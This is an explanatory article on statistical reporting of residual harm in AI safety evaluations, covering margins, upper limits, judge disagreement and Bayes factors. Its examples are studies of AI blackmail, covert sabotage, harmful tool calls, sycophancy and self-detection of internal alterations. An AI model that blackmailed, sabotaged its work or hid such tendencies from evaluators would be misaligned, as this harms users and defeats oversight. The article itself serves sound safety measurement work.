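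An official margin for AI benchmarks would be harder to justify than one for heart attacks, because a benchmark score is only a rough guide to harm in actual use. Gringras found that removing the multiple-choice options and scoring the answers with another AI model raised the score for resisting sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3% on the same questions. A regulator that required equivalence within 2 points would first have to decide which of these scores to use.

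People can also reasonably disagree about the margin. Gringras listed alternatives of 1, 3 and 5 points. ReAct and multi-agent both fail the equivalence test at 1 point and pass at 3 and 5. The published intervals fit inside any margin wider than about 1.2 points for ReAct and 1.4 for multi-agent, so readers who prefer another margin can check it against them.

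## How to report the harm that could remain

Readers can apply their own margin to a result only if researchers publish the necessary numbers. Anthropic, for example, reported blackmail scores of zero without the number of runs, and Hindustan Times reported the counts from the laboratory trial without the interval. A complete statement of a residual bound has seven parts, which the table gives for the ReAct scaffold using Gringras's results.

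| Part | ReAct scaffold |
|---|---|
| Harm measured | Answers that fail one of four safety benchmarks |
| Comparison | The same models and questions, with and without the scaffold |
| Estimate | 0.75 percentage points more failures |
| Upper limit | 1.19 points (one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Margin | 2 points, registered before data collection |
| Conditions tested | The average over six models and up to 2,617 questions |
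| Errors left out | Faulty scoring, weak attempts to elicit unsafe answers, different use in practice |

In one sentence, this becomes:

> On four safety benchmarks, six models failed an estimated 0.75 percentage points more often with the ReAct scaffold than without it. An average increase of up to 1.19 points remains compatible with the data (one-sided 95% limit), which is below the 2-point margin registered in advance. This limit does not account for scoring errors, weak attempts to elicit unsafe answers, or differences between the benchmarks and everyday use.

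Each part of that long sentence changes what a reader can conclude. An upper limit without the estimate makes the harm look worse than the data suggest, because values near the end of an interval have less support than those near the middle. *Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2021), a guide for medical researchers, makes this point and also recommends absolute scales. For ReAct, the estimate is one extra failure in about 133 answers, and the upper limit is one in 84.

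A report should also say what was compared. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, altered the internal activations of language models (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) to make harmful uses of software tools more or less common. For two Qwen models, their development tests contained no relevant tool calls to reduce, so they set the strength of the reduction to zero. Their results table lists a change of 0.00 points for these models, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. The "before" and "after" responses are the same responses, so the zero-width interval does not reflect a precise measurement. Bonás and colleagues explain this beside the table, and anyone who quotes the number needs to explain it too.

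### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval allows for chance variation in the sample, but other errors can be larger. In PRISM, AI models judged whether each response contained a harmful tool call. For Llama-3.1-70B, three judges assessed the same responses, with and without an alteration meant to reduce such calls.

| Judge | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in points (adjusted interval) |
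|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 15.0% | −38.6 (−53.8 to −21.7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 (−50.3 to −19.6) |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.3% | 5.9% | −12.4 (−20.9 to −5.6) |

All three judges found a clear reduction. But the harm that remains is 15% according to Claude and 6% according to Grok, and Grok's estimate of the change is outside Claude's interval. Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses that contained a possible violation. No human checked the labels, so we don't know which judge is most accurate. Researchers in this position should report the result under each judge, as Bonás and colleagues did.

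A test can also miss a behaviour because its prompts or scoring are too weak. One way to check is to run the test on a model known to have the behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models whether anyone had altered their internal computation, and found that none answered better than chance. To check that the test could detect this ability, Ferrara trained a copy of one model to report such changes. The copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Safety researchers can do the same with a model trained to misbehave, much as Kaur recommends trying an attack on a model known to be unsafe. This check can reveal a broken test, but a test that detects blatant misbehaviour may still miss subtle or rare kinds.

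Results may also differ in practice. The main PRISM test recorded the tool calls a model proposed but did not carry them out. One alteration reduced harmful calls by Llama-3.1-8B by 25 points in that test, but by only 18 points in a simulated environment that carried out the calls.

The interval also assumes that the researchers did not stop collecting data because they liked the result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect, in which researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. These studies found a false effect 37.6% of the time instead of 5%. Similarly, a developer who keeps adding test runs until the upper limit drops below the margin is more likely to miss a harm larger than the margin. The report should therefore explain how the developer decided on the number of runs.

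### Wordings to avoid

- **"The safeguard eliminated the harm."** The interval also includes harms above zero.
- **"We observed no effect."** Unless the estimate is exactly zero, the researchers did observe one, and should give its size.
- **"The effect was not significant, so it must be small."** In a small study, chance variation can hide a large effect, as Greenland and colleagues point out. Only the upper limit shows how large it could be.
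- **"The difference was not statistically significant"**, as the whole conclusion. Readers cannot tell whether the study excluded an important harm or was too small to find one.
- **"The model never does this."** A clean record covers only the situations tested, and even there the rate may be above zero.

Hemming and Taljaard illustrate the fourth problem with two trials. One compared N95 respirators with ordinary medical masks, and the other tested the drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir against severe COVID-19. Neither main result was statistically significant. The respirator trial probably ruled out any meaningful benefit, so its investigators could have concluded that N95 respirators probably add no protection. The drug trial's result was compatible with both benefit and harm, yet its investigators reported "no benefit".

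*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting an inconclusive result by giving the p-value and the confidence interval, then stating that the interval includes effects that could matter in practice.

### A margin chosen after the results

Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large. Researchers who have already seen their intervals can choose a margin just wide enough for their results to pass, however wide that is.

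Bonás and colleagues used a margin of 7 percentage points to test whether two methods for working out how to alter a model had the same effect. They disclosed that a reviewer had suggested the margin after they had seen the main results. All five intervals stayed within the margin, and the one that reached furthest from zero ran from −5.47 to +1.75 points. The researchers called the analysis exploratory and wrote that nobody had established that a difference of 7 points was negligible.

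The verdict depends heavily on the choice of margin. Four of the five comparisons would have passed with a margin of 5 points, three with 4 points, one with 3 points, and none with 1 point.

A margin of seven points is also a poor choice for Ministral-3-8B, because both methods changed that model's rate of harmful calls by only about 6 or 7 points. A method that changed nothing would therefore differ from a working one by about 6 points, which counts as negligible under this margin. The intervals for Ministral are much more informative than the verdict, because they exclude differences of more than about 3.4 points.

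### The tightest margin the data support

Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest margin their data would have met. For an equivalence test at the 5% level, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. If only an increase in harm matters, it is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is also the residual bound.

Ferrara used this method for the study of altered models. It measured an ability instead of a harm, but the calculation is the same. The score was the *AUROC*, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 50.07%, an advantage of 0.07 points. Ferrara could reject an advantage of 0.11 points at the 5% level, but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.0215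 points, which gives:

tightest margin = 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.0215, or about 0.105 points

An AUROC of 50.1% means ranking about one more pair in a thousand correctly than chance, which would be useless for monitoring a model. Reporting this is far more informative than reporting "no significant difference", which would also be false because the estimate is significantly above chance.

However, the limit is based on 11,216 pairs that all came from two of the eight models, and the test of all eight had only 508 usable pairs. The limit also covers only the models' yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence differed in altered runs (AUROC 64.7%).

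The scoring of unreadable answers matters even more. Ferrara left out pairs with an answer that the scoring program could not read. Counting those answers as "no change detected" would have moved a related measure, d′, from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift 32 times the size of the original estimate. If the AUROC moved in proportion, it would fall by more than 2 points, about 20 times the tightest margin. The models would still show no useful ability, since the new score would be below chance. But Ferrara's description of the effect as "unequivocally bounded" is too strong when one reasonable scoring decision could change the result this much.

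In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that researchers should generally report such a margin in place of a test. Suppose that one company would reject a scaffold that adds 1 point of failures, and another would accept up to 3 points. Learning that ReAct passed at 2 points does not help the first company. With the limit of 1.19 points, the second company can go ahead and the first knows that it needs more data. Koobs and Koning prove more generally that if the loss from a decision never decreases as the harm grows, the loss at the reported margin is an upper limit on the true loss, with the same 95% confidence.

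The idea goes back to 1976, but regulators adopted tests with a fixed margin instead. Critics, including Campbell and Gustafson, object that data will always pass a test at a margin calculated from the same data. Another objection is that an identical repeat of the study would pass at that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a reader making a decision needs a valid limit on the effect, not a test at that margin. This reply is convincing if the researchers choose the confidence level in advance. If they compare the 90%, 95% and 99% limits and then pick one, the stated confidence no longer holds. Koobs and Koning derive other limits that allow for this choice, based on a measure of evidence called an *e-value*.

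Unlike a margin fixed in advance, a reported limit does not commit anyone to how much harm is too much, so a company could publish any limit and call it acceptable. Where a regulator or the researchers set a margin beforehand, the report should give both the limit and the margin.

### "Safety confirmed"

Even a margin fixed in advance can produce a misleading report. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems whose own behaviour determines what data the evaluators see. In a simulated trial, the evaluation reported a fault in 0 of 20 fault-free components, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This was below the 20% tolerance set beforehand, so the protocol produced the label "SAFETY CONFIRMED".

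The label means that the evaluation probably raises false alarms for fewer than one in five healthy components. An evaluation that missed every real fault could receive the same label, yet someone who saw only the label would probably think that the AI system was safe. The standard was also low, since 14 components without a false alarm would have been enough to pass. Four of the simulator's 24 components were not assessed because they produced too little data.

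Zhu and Chang did most of what a good report requires. They published the limit and the tolerance, counted components instead of the much larger number of simulated episodes, and wrote that the result does not mean zero risk. They also warned that "a passed safety gate may create false assurance". A label such as "false-alarm rate below 20%" would have prevented that.

### The dispute over method

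Statisticians broadly agree that a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, but they disagree about what researchers should report instead.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence tests. They argue that decades of warnings about non-significant results have failed partly because researchers often need to show that an effect is negligible, which an ordinary test cannot do. An equivalence test can, using familiar calculations, and it requires researchers to define "negligible". In one of their examples, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers want to know whether a build-up of acid is responsible. Earlier work suggests that a loss of force this large would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set a margin of 0.1. If the test shows that the change is within that margin, acid alone does not explain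 the loss.

The main objection is that few safety studies have such a good basis for choosing a margin. The ReAct results pass with a margin of 2 points but fail with a margin of 1, so the conclusion depends on which margin is chosen. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins, but think that stating and justifying the choice at least lets others criticize it.

Greenland and colleagues prefer that researchers report estimates and intervals without sorting them into significant and non-significant. They consider this sorting unnecessary in most scientific settings and often damaging. A small change in the data can switch a result from one category to the other while barely moving the interval, and readers with different margins can all use the same interval.

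But Harshman's defence of agreed thresholds for yes-or-no decisions applies here too. A task force convened by the president of the American Statistical Association concluded in 2021 that significance tests remain valid when researchers use and interpret them properly. Intervals can also be misused. Patra and Jha describe an analysis of 23,551 medical trials, which estimated that "95%" intervals contain the true effect only about 90% of the time for results that researchers typically report as significant. A developer who publishes only the most reassuring of many intervals would create a similar bias.

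Neither approach can provide evidence for an effect of exactly zero over every tiny alternative. A *Bayes factor* can measure support for the hypothesis that the harm is gone. It divides the probability of the data if the effect is exactly zero by their average probability if it is not. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives the usual guide that a Bayes factor of 3 is moderate evidence for zero, 10 is strong evidence, and values near 1 are inconclusive.

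The main objection is that the average depends on which effects the researcher considered plausible beforehand. For example, if one of the models that committed no covert sabotage in 20 runs has a true rate of zero, the probability of this result is 100%. The table gives the average probability under two other assumptions.

| Plausible rates if not zero | Average probability of 20 clean runs | Bayes factor for exactly zero |
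|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 1/21, or 4.8% | 21 |
| Anything from 0% to 5%, equally likely | 63% | 1.6 |

The same 20 runs can be strong evidence that the model never sabotages its work, or almost no evidence, depending on the prior. One prior gives half its weight to sabotage rates above 50%, which the data easily exclude, so a rate of zero fits much better by comparison. Another concentrates on the low rates that would worry a developer who already expects good behaviour. More runs help, but the result still depends on the prior. With 1,000 clean runs, the second prior gives a Bayes factor of about 50, but a prior that covers rates from 0% to 0.1% brings it back to 1.6.

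A large Bayes factor in favor of a zero rate can also leave zero improbable if it was implausible to begin with. Halsey explains that the final odds are the initial odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. If the initial odds were 100 to 1 against a rate of exactly zero, a Bayes factor of 21 would still leave them at about 5 to 1 against. Such initial doubt is reasonable for language models because they usually generate words partly at random and give even unlikely answers some small probability.

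The choice of method may matter less than the dispute suggests. One simulation study recommended a type of Bayes factor that tests for a negligible effect. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) repeated the simulations with the methods set to be equally strict, and Bayes factors and equivalence tests then had almost the same error rates. For most safety studies, the upper limit is the most useful result to report because it requires neither a margin nor a prior. An equivalence or non-inferiority test is worth adding if someone set a defensible margin in advance. A Bayes factor for an effect of exactly zero makes sense only if zero is a realistic possibility, and researchers should then report it under several priors.

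### When a claim of elimination is justified

Researchers can sometimes justify a claim that a harm has been eliminated by showing that its cause was removed. They must be able to check the removal directly, without relying on the absence of harm in a sample.

An alteration to a model's computation might distort how the model reads the question about whether anything has changed. In some runs of the experiment, Ferrara therefore switched the alteration off before the model read the question, so it could not act directly on that reading. Anyone can confirm this from the code. One analysis of these runs had only 12 usable pairs for one model and 10 for another, far too few to exclude such a distortion by counting, but switching the alteration off rules out the direct effect regardless of the number of pairs.

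Similarly, if a company removes an AI assistant's access to email and checks the permissions, it can say that it has eliminated email as a route to blackmail, but not that it has eliminated blackmail if the assistant can still post in the company's chat. The claim also has to be limited to the people for whom the harm was eliminated. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it removed the cause of harm for future patients, but the follow-up of former patients could not rule out a lasting increase in their risk.

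Safety training rarely meets this standard, because developers cannot yet inspect a trained model and confirm that a tendency is gone. Ferrara's results show how misleading a model's answers can be. None of the eight models' answers reliably identified the alterations, but a simple classifier applied to the internal activations of two of the models detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After training on only 800 examples, one of these models identified the alterations perfectly in its answers. The information was already in the model before that training, although its answers gave no useful sign of it. A harmful behaviour that disappears after safety training could likewise return after a little more training.

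Statistics are still useful after a verified removal. The company could check a random sample of 300 of its assistants, and if none had access to email, the one-sided upper limit on the share that still do would be about 1%. Tests can also show whether the software works as designed, as Kadadekar's 4,006 identical outputs did for speculative decoding. The company should also compare the total number of threats sent by any route before and after the change, and report an upper limit on those that remain. Removing email would have eliminated one cause but very little of the harm if most of the threats had always gone through the chat.
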